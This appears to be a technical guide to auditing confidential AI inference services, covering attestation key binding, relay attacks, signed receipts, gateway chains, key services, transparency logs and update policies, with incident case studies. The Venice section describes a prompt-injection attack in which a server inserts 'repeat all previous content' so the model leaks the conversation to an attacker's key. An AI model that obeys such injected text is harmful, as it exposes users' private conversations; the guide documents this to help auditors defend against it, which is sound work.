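A name check works only if the server labels its model honestly, because a provider could return the requested name with any model's answer. Prem warns its customers that the model name in a response is no substitute for assurance. A commitment to the weights would also have caught a dishonest label, provided the client had tied the name DeepSeek-V3.1 to one particular root. Tinfoil's router contains a fixed list that ties each model name to a repository, and the router's measurement covers the list.

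### Secret weights

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes how a company with a proprietary model keeps the weights encrypted outside the CVM. The company can still publish a root hash of the weights. If the measured code enforces that hash, and the hash is the same in June and December, the service used the same weights in both months. Two customers can also compare root hashes to check whether they got the same model.

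The root doesn't identify the model. An outsider can test a guess by wrapping a public model and comparing roots. This would expose a provider that sold an unaltered public model as its own, but changing a single weight defeats the test. If the root covers the encrypted file, encrypting the same weights under a new key also changes the root, so an auditor comparing roots over time should ask exactly what the provider hashed.

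A root also does not show how the model behaves. To establish that, an evaluator with access to the weights would have to test them and publish the results with the root. Users could then confirm that the service runs the file the evaluator tested, but they would have to trust the evaluator's results.

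## Encryption and signing key certificates

Evidence about a machine's image, processor, GPU and model protects a prompt only if the client encrypts the prompt to a key that only that machine can decrypt with. A certificate for an encryption key must prove that the attested CVM generated the key pair, that the private key can't leave the CVM, and that this client is using the matching public key. A signing key needs the same proof, except that the client uses the public key to verify answers.

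Because the processor signs the report data without interpreting it, only the source code can show where the key came from. The auditor finds the function that generates the key pair, confirms that it runs inside the CVM, and checks whether anything writes the private key to a disk, a log or the network.

Bednar points out that a key that exists only in the CVM's memory is lost when the machine restarts. A provider has to restart its machines to install a new image, so the auditor can compare the keys before and after a release. If a key is unchanged, the CVM either stored it somewhere or got it from outside.

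### A hash of the key in the report data

If a service has one key, the client hashes the key it is about to use together with the nonce it sent, and compares the result with the report data in the signed report. Services often have several keys. Phala's gateway lists its keys for signing receipts, encrypting messages and TLS, and the report data covers the nonce and a hash of the whole list. In Phala's procedure, an auditor puts the list into its standard form (one extra space would change the hash), computes the hash, and checks that the signed report data combines this hash with the nonce. The client also has to confirm that the key it uses is listed for the right purpose.

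Client software can appear to do this without making the comparison. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*, a guide for developers, includes sample code that requests an attestation, checks that a field called "verified" is true and that the response repeats the client's nonce, and then encrypts to the key in the same response. Venice's server supplies all three, so a dishonest server could set the field to true, repeat the nonce, insert its own key and read every prompt. Further down, the guide tells developers not to rely on that field and to check the key against the report data, but the sample code relies on the field and doesn't check the key. An auditor can test any client by replacing the key in an otherwise valid response and checking that the client refuses to send anything.

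### A web certificate that carries the report

Most clients already open a TLS connection, so a provider can bind the TLS key itself. A CVM in Tinfoil's design does this at boot:

1. It generates a key pair for TLS.
2. It asks the processor for an attestation report over the public key.
3. It encodes the report so that it fits into the certificate's list of names.
4. It orders a certificate for that key, with the encoded report in it, from a public certificate authority.

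Other designs put only a hash of the report in the certificate. The auditor then has to get the report separately, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

The certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, but it doesn't check the report. Anyone who controls the domain could copy the report from a genuine certificate into a new certificate for a different key. The auditor therefore hashes the public key in the certificate and compares the result with the report data. A copied report fails because it contains the hash of the original CVM's key. The client then has to compare the attested key with the one the server uses on the live connection. Tinfoil's client does this before it sends any data, so a machine in between can pass on the encrypted traffic but can't read it.

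Key binding also gives some protection against old reports. Tinfoil's JavaScript client gets the report from a caching proxy by default, and a cached report can't contain a nonce the client has just chosen. But an attacker gains little from serving an old report if the private key it refers to disappeared with the machine. This protection fails if someone copied the key first, as the attackers did in Hess and colleagues' scenario for WhatsApp.

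Public certificates also appear in certificate transparency logs, which lets an auditor look for suspicious ones later.

### Relayed reports and the live connection

A relay attack like the one Sardar describes needs no break-in if the report data contains only the client's nonce. The attacker gets a new report from a genuine CVM and sends it to the client along with the attacker's own public key.

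Adding a hash of the CVM's public key to the report data stops this attack, unless the attacker has stolen the matching private key. Meta's client_random number doesn't stop an attacker who has that key, because the client sends the number unencrypted and the attacker can reuse it in a second connection to the genuine CVM.

A better value comes from the handshake, the exchange at the start of a TLS connection in which the two sides agree on a secret. Each side contributes a new random share, and the secret depends on both. An attacker in the middle has to complete two handshakes, one with the client and one with the CVM. If F is the function that derives a value for this purpose, the two connections give:

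v₁ = F(secret of client and attacker, messages of their handshake)

v₂ = F(secret of attacker and CVM, messages of their handshake)

The CVM puts v₂ into the report data because v₂ is the value for its own connection. The client calculates v₁, finds that the two differ, and stops. A stolen TLS key doesn't help the attacker here, since the genuine CVM won't request a report over v₁. Trail of Bits points developers to the draft *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, which specifies a scheme of this type.

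The auditor has to check in the code that the client calculates the value from its own connection instead of accepting a copy from the server, and that nobody outside the CVM can choose the report data. If the service has a route that returns a report over any 64 bytes the caller supplies, an attacker can request a report over v₁.

### Encrypting the message itself

JavaScript in a browser can't see which TLS key the server used, so a web page can't compare it with the attested key. Some companies also put their own server between their users and the service, to check logins or add an API key, and the user's TLS connection ends at that server. In both cases the client can encrypt the message separately from the connection.

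According to Tinfoil's documentation in early 2026, its chat website couldn't check the connection and relied on later audits. In the current design, the client fetches the CVM's attested key for HPKE, a standard way of encrypting data to a public key, and uses it to encrypt the body of each request. The response body is encrypted too, but the headers stay readable so that servers in between can route the request.

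The auditor compares the HPKE key that the client uses with the key in the attestation evidence. The auditor should also record a request as the intermediate server receives it and list everything that server can still read or change, including headers that look like routing information, since they may have other effects.

### The answer key in Venice's encrypted mode

Venice's encrypted mode also encrypts messages separately from the connection. Miller traces the format to NEAR AI and says Phala kept it as its older path. The client makes a temporary key pair for the session and encrypts the prompt to the protected machine's public key. It sends its public key in a header, X-Venice-TEE-Client-Pub-Key, so the protected machine can encrypt the answer to it. The encryption doesn't cover this header, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request.

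In November 2026, the security researcher KTibow reported that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could replace the user's key with their own. The protected machine would then encrypt the answer to the attacker's key.

The user probably wouldn't notice that the attacker had read an answer. In Venice's sample code, each piece of an answer arrives with a new public key from the sender, which the client combines with its own private key to decrypt that piece. Nothing ties the sender's key to the attested machine, so the attacker can read an answer and encrypt it again to the user's real key, and the user's software will display it as usual. The sample code also displays pieces that arrive unencrypted.

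The prompts were at risk too. KTibow wrote on X on 25 November that Venice or Phala could read the conversation by injecting the instruction "repeat all previous content". Anyone can encrypt a message to the protected machine's public key, so Venice's server could add its own message to the user's request. The model would repeat the conversation, and the protected machine would encrypt the result to the attacker's key. All the hardware evidence would remain valid during this attack. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's own and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw.

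A fix has to tie the answer key, which is the client's public key in the request header, to the encrypted prompt. Venice's sample code uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that can also detect changes to additional data, but the code gives it no additional data. The client could supply its public key as the additional data when it encrypts each message. The protected machine would then have to decrypt each message using the key in the header as the additional data, and reject the request if any message failed. If someone replaced the key in the header, the user's messages would fail to decrypt. Oblivious HTTP, a standard for anonymous requests, avoids sending a separate answer key because both sides derive one from the secret used to encrypt the request.

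Venice's guide still described the unprotected header on 25 November 2026. Venice doesn't appear to have published a reply or a fix.

The guide also says that only user and system messages need encryption, and its sample code leaves all other messages unencrypted. Chat programs usually send the whole conversation with each new question. A program built on the sample would therefore send the model's earlier answers to Venice in plain text from the second question onwards, even if nobody had changed the header. An auditor should record the traffic of a three-question conversation to see whether a particular client does this. The guide acknowledges that descriptions of the tools the model may call are also sent unencrypted.

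### WhatsApp's OHTTP keys

An encryption key can reveal who sent a message even if nobody can read the message. WhatsApp uses Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) so that Meta can't tell which user a request came from. The phone encrypts the request with a gateway's public key and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the request. The gateway removes the outer layer of encryption but sees only the relay's address.

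This arrangement hides users only if many of them share the gateway's key. In finding TOB-WAPI-3, Hess and colleagues reported that a malicious server could give each client a different OHTTP key and record who received which. When a request came through the relay, the key that decrypted it would identify the sender, even if the relay worked correctly. To identify one person, the server would need only two keys, one for the target and one for everyone else.

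A further layer of encryption protects the request's content until it is inside the CVM, so this flaw doesn't expose messages by itself. It would help an attacker who had already broken into one CVM. Normally that attacker would see only the requests that happened to arrive there, but if they could identify senders, they could direct a chosen person's requests to the compromised CVM.

The OHTTP standard requires a safeguard against client-specific keys. Apple publishes the keys for its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, where anyone can look for extra ones. An attestation report over the key wouldn't be enough, since a genuine CVM can hold many keys and attest to each. An auditor can fetch the key from several accounts and networks at about the same time and compare the results. This would expose a server that gives everyone a different key, but would probably miss a special key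 for one target. To rule that out, each client has to compare its own key with a public record.

Trail of Bits reports that Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four, and left eight of low or informational severity unresolved. Anyone who relies on WhatsApp to hide users' identities will want to check the status of TOB-WAPI-3 in the audit report, which also gives Meta's reasons for leaving those eight.

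### Keys issued by an attested key service

A key from a separate key service can survive a restart, and several machines can share it. The service runs in its own TEE. It checks a CVM's attestation report, derives a key for the CVM's application, and signs a certificate for that key with the service's root key.

The auditor verifies the certificate's signature with the root key and checks that root key against the key service's own attestation report. The CVM's evidence must also identify the same key service. On dstack, an RTMR3 event records the key service's identity. Without that comparison, the operator could run a second key service, keep a copy of its root key, and issue certificates that look equally valid.

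If the service follows its published code, a certificate of this kind shows only that the key went to machines that passed the service's test. The provider should say what happens to the key when it withdraws an image with a known flaw. If the key stays the same, anyone who extracted it from the old image can keep using it.

### Checking a signed answer

The signed record of an answer, often called a receipt, usually contains hashes of the request and the answer. The check has five steps:

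1. Save the exact request and answer, along with the receipt and the attestation report. The report may be hard to get after the machine restarts.
2. Hash the request and the answer, and compare the results with the hashes in the receipt.
3. Verify the receipt's signature.
4. Find the public key that verified it among the signing keys that the attestation report covers.
5. Verify the report and compare its measurement with the expected one.

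The fourth step is harder when a service runs many machines, because the machine that provides the report may not be the one that signed the answer. To handle this, Phala puts a software identifier and the hash of the key list into each receipt. The auditor then searches the reports from all the service's machines for the same two values.

If every step succeeds, the attested software signed this text with a key that the report covers. To conclude that the machine also produced the text, the auditor has to read the code and confirm that it signs only what the model server returned. If the signing key belongs to a gateway, the signature shows only what the gateway passed on.

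The signature also doesn't rule out that someone else read the answer. In the attack on Venice's answer key, a signature over the plain text would still have been valid, because the attacker could pass the text on unchanged.

### The draft Attested Inference Receipt

Providers have their own receipt formats, so an auditor may need a different program for each. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common format. It isn't a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless renewed.

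Each receipt covers one request and has sixteen required entries and two optional ones. The software in the CVM signs all of them, but the signature alone doesn't make them true. How far an outsider can check them varies:

| Entry | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and the answer | Recompute them from saved copies |
| Hash of the model files | Compare it with a known hash |
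| Nonce | Only the party that chose it can check it |
| Hash of the attestation report, and the measurements | Get the report, verify it and compare |
| Time, model name, position in the sequence | No independent check |
| "Production" or "evaluation" mode | No independent check, so use it only to reject "evaluation" |

On Intel hardware, the draft gives this rule for binding the signing key:

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ signing key ‖ nonce ‖ further evidence)

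The resulting hash is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the report data. The rule puts a length before every field whose size could vary. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", so two different sets of inputs could have the same hash. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the report data in the Intel quote.

The CVM must use the signing key only for receipts. If it also signed login tokens, for instance, an attacker might find a token that some program would accept as a receipt. Venice's sample code breaks this rule by encrypting prompts to the same key that the guide provides for verifying answers.

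Tsyrulnikov distinguishes a check of the receipt alone from a full check that includes the attestation report, and forbids presenting the receipt-only check as proof that a TEE was involved. The full check must also require the measurements that identify the application. On Intel machines, the draft makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, but dstack records the application and its container list in RTMR3. A receipt could therefore omit RTMR3 and still match the report on every measurement it contains.

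Even after a full check, the auditor must trust that the software in the CVM hashed the data it actually processed. The two hashes identify a request and an answer, but they don't prove that the model produced the answer from the request. The attestation report often dates from when the machine started, so it doesn't show when this request ran. An auditor who arrives a month later can't use the nonce to check freshness and can't tell whether any receipts are missing.

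The draft covers only Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves, so WhatsApp's AMD machines couldn't issue such a receipt. It also leaves out GPU evidence, so a receipt from an Intel machine doesn't show whether its GPU was in confidential mode.

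## Following the prompt through gateways and other machines

A key certificate covers one machine, but a request to a confidential service often passes through several, and the machine that first decrypts the request may not run the model. The auditor therefore has to find every machine that handles the prompt and decide what evidence to require for each.

### Drawing the path

It's best to map each model separately, because one brand can use several hosts. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* traced one of Venice's encrypted models to NEAR AI's machines and another to Phala's, so an audit of the first would have provided little information about the second.

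The auditor first finds the machine that holds the private key matching the public key the client encrypts with. Machines before that point carry only encrypted text. From there, the auditor follows the request through the code to the GPU, noting each program that receives it and each connection that program opens. The auditor repeats this for optional features such as web search, since each can add a machine. For every point where the prompt exists in plain text, the auditor then needs to apply the whole checklist or explain in writing why part of it doesn't apply.

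| Point on the path | What it can read | What the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that forwards encrypted prompts | Headers, sizes and times | Proof that it holds no decryption key, and a test of what it can change |
| Gateway or router that decrypts | The whole prompt | The whole checklist |
| Proxy and model server in one CVM | The whole prompt | One set of hardware evidence, but a code review of both |
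| GPU | The whole prompt | GPU evidence tied to the CVM |
| Safety filter | The prompt and often the answer | The whole checklist if it runs on another machine |
| Tool server, such as web search | A query that may quote the prompt | The whole checklist, or a clear warning to the user |
| Key service | No prompts, but keys that can expose them | The whole checklist |
| Billing server | Usage records | A review of the code that writes the records |

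A gateway that can't decrypt anything may still do harm. Venice's, for example, could replace the answer key. Web search poses a different problem because ordinary search engines don't provide attestations. The most a service can do is tell users that their search terms leave the protected machines and let them turn the feature off.

Planted secrets can reveal a point that the map has missed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos put unique web links and credentials into about two million prompts sent through AI hosting companies. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of them and is adapting the method for its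 own use, as it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

An auditor can do the same on a small scale, using a different secret for each model and feature so that any secret that turns up elsewhere also indicates the route it took. If none turns up, that is only weak evidence against a leak, because the test can't detect someone who stores prompts without using what is in them.

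### How one machine can vouch for the next

A client often can't itself check every machine that handles its prompt. The model servers may refuse outside connections, and the provider may add and remove them throughout the day. Many services therefore chain the verification. The client checks the first machine, and that machine's measured code checks the second before forwarding the prompt.

Suppose the client has established that machine A runs a certain program, and the program forwards prompts only to machines that pass a certain test. The client then knows that machine B passed the test, although it never saw B's attestation report. The same argument extends to a third machine if B's program applies a test of its own. It holds under three conditions:

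- The rule for accepting the next machine is part of what the hardware measures. If the operator can edit the rule, the operator can admit a machine that copies prompts, and A's measurement stays the same.
- A failed check stops the request. A program that notes the failure in a log and forwards the prompt anyway has protected nothing.
- The connection is tied to the key in B's attestation. Otherwise A can check a genuine machine and then send the prompt to a different one.

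To test the second condition, the auditor should look for switches that turn the checks off. Miller reports that attackers breached a Phala server that was running in a developer bypass mode.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because Sardar's relay attacks work on connections between machines as well as those from a phone. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast, software for running groups of containers in CVMs, among the affected products. The auditor should find out exactly what each machine's report data covers at every link.

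Machine A also has to make every check a careful client would, including those on revocation, patch levels and debug mode. Users can't see whether it does, so someone has to read the code for these checks. Chaining also doesn't protect against a bug in an approved machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a breach in which an intruder who exploited such a bug could have watched confidential requests as the server processed them.

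### Tinfoil's router

In Tinfoil's service, the client checks a router that runs in its own CVM, and the router checks the machine that runs the requested model. Tinfoil compiles the list that maps model names to repositories into the router program, so moving a model to another repository requires a new router release with a new measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary servers, which run outside any TEE, give the router only a list of candidate machine names, so they can't change how the router checks those machines.

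For each proposed machine, the router:

1. fetches the attestation report and verifies it up to AMD's or Intel's root certificate;
2. looks up the latest release in the model's repository, verifies the build service's signature and the entry in the transparency log, and reads the expected measurement;
3. compares the two measurements, and never sends requests to a machine that doesn't match;
4. fixes the TLS key from the report as the only key it will accept for requests to that machine.

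The router repeats the check at intervals and whenever a machine's TLS key changes, and it drops a machine whose attestation has expired. This meets the conditions for a sound chain, except that the measured file fixes only the repository, and the router looks up the latest release while it is running. Anyone who can publish a release there, whether Tinfoil's staff or someone who has taken over their account, can change the software that reads prompts without changing the router's measurement. The release has to appear in the public log, so an auditor can find it afterwards, but a client that accepts only one router measurement won't block it. The auditor should also check whether someone who controls the answer to the router's lookup could make the router accept an old release with a known flaw.

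The router publishes a list of the machines it has admitted, with each machine's repository, release, expected measurement and key fingerprints. The list also names machines that failed. An auditor should verify the router first and read the list over that same connection, because a copy from anywhere else is not evidence of which machines the router admitted. Each answer has a header naming the machine that served it, so the auditor can look up that machine in the list. Outsiders may not be able to reach the model machines directly, but anyone can check the public release files offline.

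An auditor should also test how the client behaves when a check fails. Tinfoil's library for the Go programming language fetches a list of routers, tries to verify each, and falls back to a default address if all of them fail. The auditor should make every check fail, including the one on the default address, and confirm that no prompt leaves the computer.

### The unset list at NEAR AI

NEAR AI's gateway also runs in a TEE and checks the machines behind it. It used to find those machines through an address that the operator could rewrite. Between March and April 2026, NEAR AI removed that address and made the gateway verify each machine's Intel quote, RTMR3 register and GPU evidence before using that machine. *Is private inference real yet?* found in May that a gap remained because nobody had set ALLOWED_COMPOSE_HASHES, the list of configurations the gateway should accept.

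With the list unset, the gateway accepted any Intel CVM with up-to-date patches. It checked each quote cryptographically but had no expected value to compare the result with, so an operator could have started a genuine CVM containing a program that saves prompts, and it would have passed. According to the registry, there is no sign that anyone exploited the gap, and NEAR AI may have closed it since.

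The operator has to write the list of approved hashes into the measured configuration itself. If the operator supplies the list when the gateway starts, the measurement won't cover its value, as with RedPill's login key. An outsider can look for the hashes in the configuration, because NEAR AI's *nearai cloud verifier* fetches the gateway's attestation without an API key and prints the attested container settings.

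The Hermes client avoids this gap by checking each model itself. It stores the model's approved application identity, configuration hashes, operating-system hash and key-service key, and won't connect if any of them changes. Each NEAR AI release therefore stops the client from working until someone has reviewed and added the new values. The registry gave NEAR AI a passing grade only for users of a client that makes these checks and also encrypts end to end. Anyone using ordinary software depended on the gateway with the unset list.

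### Bednar's audit of Venice through Phala

In August 2026 Bednar, who wrote the program venice-e2ee-proxy, followed a longer path. On the user's computer, the program encrypts prompts to a key in an Intel attestation. Venice's servers pass the encrypted text to a gateway run by Phala, which decrypts it and sends the plain text to an attested inference router. The router then sends it to a GPU machine.

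Bednar verified this chain through the second hop, which seems to mean as far as the inference router. The gateway checked the next machine's attestation and tied the TLS connection to the key in that attestation. On Venice's route, however, the gateway recorded the result of the check and could forward the prompt even if the check failed.

Two months earlier, Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) had advertised "fail-closed forwarding" as a feature. Both accounts can be true if each route has its own settings, so an auditor has to test the route the customer uses. A signed record of a failed check would help an investigator later, but the prompt would already have been forwarded.

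Bednar also found that the gateway compiled its own program each time it started, using a cache that survived restarts, so no measurement covered the finished program. The instructions in *private ai gateway*, the project's public code, describe the same process. The boot process cleans the source code folder but not the separate folder that holds the compiler and partly compiled files. Someone who once gained write access to that second folder could plant an altered file there, and a later build might include it even though the source was clean. The instructions advise production users to publish an image that already contains the compiler, so that the image's hash covers the compiler too.

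The gateway's development image and possible root login key made such access conceivable. The measured settings also allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests. Anyone who read the configuration could at least see these settings, but the attestation did not cover the model's weights or the software that served the model.

Bednar concluded that the attestation proves a narrower configuration than "private inference" suggests, but still gives users much more than an ordinary promise not to log. That conclusion seems fair if the attacker controls only Venice's network and reads the traffic passing through it. The evidence that prompts were protected from Phala, which ran the gateway, was much weaker, because a forwarding rule that tolerates failure and a possible root login both leave that protection up to the operator. The audit also missed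 Venice's answer-key flaw.

### Key services

A key service may be able to expose every prompt even if it never receives one. Anyone who copies the root keys of Phala's key service can use them outside any TEE to calculate the keys derived from them. With a service's TLS key, the thief can impersonate that service in new connections. If the service also derives its message-encryption key from the root keys, the thief can decrypt prompts recorded months earlier.

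After confirming from the CVM's event log which key service it uses, the auditor should:

1. Get the key service's own attestation report and put it through the whole checklist, source code included.
2. Find the rule by which it releases keys. zkSecurity notes that dstack records an application's hash before the CVM receives its keys, so the service can base its decision on the application that is about to run.
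3. Find out who can approve new applications and new versions of the key service. Phala can keep both lists in smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain, so an outsider can query them. The auditor also needs to know who can change the contracts.
4. Look for settings that switch off attestation, and check that the measurement covers their values.

The last step comes from an audit that staff at NEAR One, a developer of the NEAR blockchain, carried out using Claude. They found that dstack's key service releases its root private keys without requiring attestation if a setting called quote_enabled is false. When NEAR One reported this, no person had yet confirmed that it was a security flaw. Whether it matters for a particular service depends on that setting, which an auditor can check if the operator has included it in the measured configuration.

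Controlling who can change an application matters as much as controlling the keys. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an attacker who added a start-up script to other customers' CVMs. The script may have read those customers' decrypted settings.

*Is private inference real yet?* gave Phala's key service its lowest grade in May 2026. The service's configuration identified container images by tags that someone could move to other code, and no public record listed its upgrades. In the blockchain entry for NEAR AI's key service, all four fields for information about the service were empty, so an outsider couldn't trace the root public key to an attested machine. An auditor should report that any key that depends on either service rests on trust in that service's operator.

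A service can avoid most of this by generating its encryption keys inside each CVM and letting them disappear at shutdown, as Tinfoil does with its TLS keys.

### Usage records

Providers have to bill customers for usage, so measured code deliberately sends some information out. The billing records from Tinfoil's router contain the API key, the model, token counts (with cached input tokens counted separately), times, request identifiers, the type of request and the machine that served it. The router also sends the API key and model name to enforce usage limits.

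Encryption can't keep the prompt out of these records, because the program that writes them can read the prompt. Only the program's code can prevent a leak, so the auditor should find the function that builds each record and trace every field back to its origin. Numbers and entries from a fixed list are easy to rule out as leaks. Free text and identifiers need more care. A 16-byte identifier could carry sixteen letters of the prompt in every record if the code took it from the text instead of generating it at random. Error reports and monitoring data need the same checks, since programmers often add them later and with less thought.

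If the code is public, the auditor can also run the router on a test machine, connect it to a dummy billing server, and save everything the server receives. Two prompts of equal length but different wording should produce records that differ only in times and identifiers. The test should also include requests that fail or break off halfway.

Billing records reveal something about a customer's work even when they contain only what they should. Token counts give the length of a prompt and its answer, and the number of cached tokens can show that a request continues an earlier conversation. Together with the API key and the time, they show the provider when a customer worked and how much. Much of this would be visible without billing. Cohere's *Security Model* lists timing, sizes and the model being called among the things an observer can still see when the content is protected. A customer for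 whom that pattern is sensitive, such as a law firm working on an unannounced merger, needs to know which fields the provider keeps and for how long. Attestation can't show either once the records have left the CVM.

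## Public logs and software updates

An audit covers only the version that the auditor read. The provider can later install different software, or keep the audited version for most users and send one customer to a machine with an altered image. That machine still produces a valid attestation report, and a client that gets its expected measurement from the provider will accept it. Transparency logs limit both practices if clients accept only measurements that appear in a public log, because any change the provider makes to the software is then visible to anyone who reads the log.

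### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that dm-verity uses for disks. The log's operator regularly signs the tree's root hash together with its size and the time. For a log of four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, slightly simplified:

R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The client hashes the entry, combines that hash with others from the tree, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes.

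A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the client last looked. After two more entries, the root is:

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆)

A client that kept R₄ needs only h₅₆ to check the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed one of the first four entries, it couldn't produce a proof that fits R₄. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) therefore has clients store the signed root of the largest tree they have seen and demand a consistency proof between that root and the new one.

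Some clients check less than this. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the "inclusion proof" is a statement signed by the log operator that the entry is in the log, so the device relies on the operator to protect its signing key.

The operator can also keep two logs and show each to different people. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, call this a split view, and call the replay of an older, valid history a rollback. Each version passes its own checks, so readers have to compare the roots they received, or independent parties called witnesses have to check them. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore promised to "soon" build witnessing into Rekor, the log that many software projects use. An auditor should check whether the log has witnesses.

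Running the log inside a TEE doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a provider can start two such logs and both will pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues use the log's public key as its identity and have the user confirm that the inference machine writes to that log.

Someone also has to read the log's entries, because a log accepts malicious releases as readily as honest ones. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that most of the log's benefit is lost without monitoring. The company helped prepare rekor-monitor, a free program that watches Rekor for new entries under a chosen identity. It is mainly meant for developers who want to know if someone has misused their identity. The provider of a confidential inference service could itself publish a malicious release, so an outsider has to watch the provider's identity and investigate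 every release that nobody has reviewed.

### Four public records

| Record | What it contains | Who can write | What an auditor can reconstruct months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, for builds | The hash of a release, with the repository and workflow that signed it | Anyone, but only the provider's build workflow can sign under its own identity | Which releases existed and when |
| Certificate transparency, for machine starts | Each web certificate, which may include a hash of the attestation report | Mainly certificate authorities, acting for whoever controls the domain | When new keys appeared, and which software used them if someone kept the reports |
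| Blockchain, for approved configurations | Every change to the list of approved hashes | The owner of the contract | Which configurations could get keys on a given day |
| Apple's release log | Measurements of all the code on Private Cloud Compute machines | Apple | Which releases Apple's devices would accept, and their binaries |

For each release, Tinfoil's build workflow signs the expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's log. The entry doesn't show whether Tinfoil ever ran the release.

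Certificate transparency comes closer to that, because each Tinfoil CVM requests a new web certificate when it starts. Tinfoil's *Verification Types* describes certificates that contain the whole CPU report, which would let an auditor read the measurement years later. In the newer design, the certificate contains only a hash, so the auditor needs a saved copy of the report. Tinfoil doesn't offer a supported tool for searching these records and repeating the verification, but an auditor can still list the certificates for Tinfoil's domain and ask for each one's report. The auditor should record any certificate without a matching report as an open finding.

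Services can also use the blockchain record to block unapproved software. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes a design in which each application has a contract that lists approved configuration hashes and approved machines. Phala's key service checks both lists before it releases keys. Phala runs a separate contract that lists the approved operating-system images. At Lit Protocol, several people have to sign each change to the configuration list, and every change is a public transaction on the Base blockchain. The history shows which configurations the owner approved, but not which of them a machine was running.

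Apple's devices encrypt requests only to machines whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the binaries of each release within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so outsiders must examine much of the release by analysing its binaries.

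In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet and says the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Anyone auditing a day in that period has to establish which protections were active on that day.

### Accepting updates

A client needs a rule for accepting new versions. The strictest rule is to pin an exact digest, so that the client accepts only the hash of the version the auditor reviewed. The Hermes client does this for NEAR AI's releases. But an urgent security fix also changes the hash, and the client then stops working until someone approves the new one. A company with security staff can manage this, but most individuals can't, and people who approve every new hash without reviewing the release gain little from pinning.

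Pinning a release by its version tag makes the pin easier to read and discuss, but the repository's owner may be able to move the tag to different code.

A client can also accept any release from a named repository. Users then receive security fixes without having to do anything, but they receive malicious releases the same way, and the log may only help investigators afterwards. This policy still seems the most realistic choice for ordinary users, if somebody watches the log and can warn them.

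A notice period gives outsiders time to read an update before it handles any prompts. Phala describes an optional timelock, which enforces a wait between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. If the update fixes a security flaw, the old version remains vulnerable during the wait, and attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw. A provider could allow a shorter wait for emergencies, but an attacker who controlled the approvals could then label a malicious update an emergency to shorten its review.

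*Is private inference real yet?* uses a notice period as one of its criteria, but doesn't require one for NEAR AI. The registry argues that NEAR AI's inference service stores no private data, so users are protected enough if their client refuses each new version until someone has reviewed it. That argument wouldn't apply to a service that keeps conversations or disk keys, because a new version could read what users had sent to the old one. Users of such a service need the notice period to get their data out.

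Requiring several approvers delays updates less. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* estimates that an urgent fix then takes minutes to hours instead of seconds. The CVM keeps running the old configuration until the approval is on the blockchain and the operator confirms the update. Requiring several approvers doesn't help outsiders who want to read the code before the update, unless the approvers agree to wait for them.

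### Tinfoil's pins and the seven-day limit

Tinfoil's Go verifier and command-line program let the user choose among these rules by how much they write after the repository's name:

| Reference | What the client accepts |
|---|---|
| owner/repo | Any release from the repository with a current freshness statement |
| owner/repo@v1.2.3 | Only a release with that tag |
| owner/repo@sha256:digest | Only a release file with that exact hash |
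| owner/repo@v1.2.3@sha256:digest | Only a release that matches both |

All four also require valid build provenance, the usual hardware checks and a freshness statement, which by default can be at most seven days old. The shortest form doesn't require the newest release, so it relies on the freshness statement to keep a host from offering a long-abandoned version.

Suppose a release gets its last statement on a Tuesday, and someone finds a serious flaw in it on Wednesday. A dishonest host can keep presenting that statement until it expires the following Tuesday. After that, clients refuse the release, even if they have pinned its exact hash. Their users lose the service until they choose a new version, but no longer send prompts to software with a known flaw. A shorter limit would make clients refuse the flawed release sooner, but a brief failure in issuing statements would then cause an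 outage.

Pinning and the freshness checks both depend on V3 attestation, which Tinfoil's documentation labels as beta while the company deploys it. A user should test both before relying on them, by pinning a wrong hash and presenting an expired statement.

A pin also covers only the machine the client connects to. In the design that Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes, pinning the router's release doesn't pin the releases on the model machines behind it.

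### The Phala Cloud incident of 31 May to 1 June 2026

Phala Cloud rents out CVMs that run dstack. A customer can give a CVM a pre-launch script, which runs with full privileges just before the containers start and can read the customer's decrypted secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker replaced this script on roughly 100 CVMs belonging to other people.

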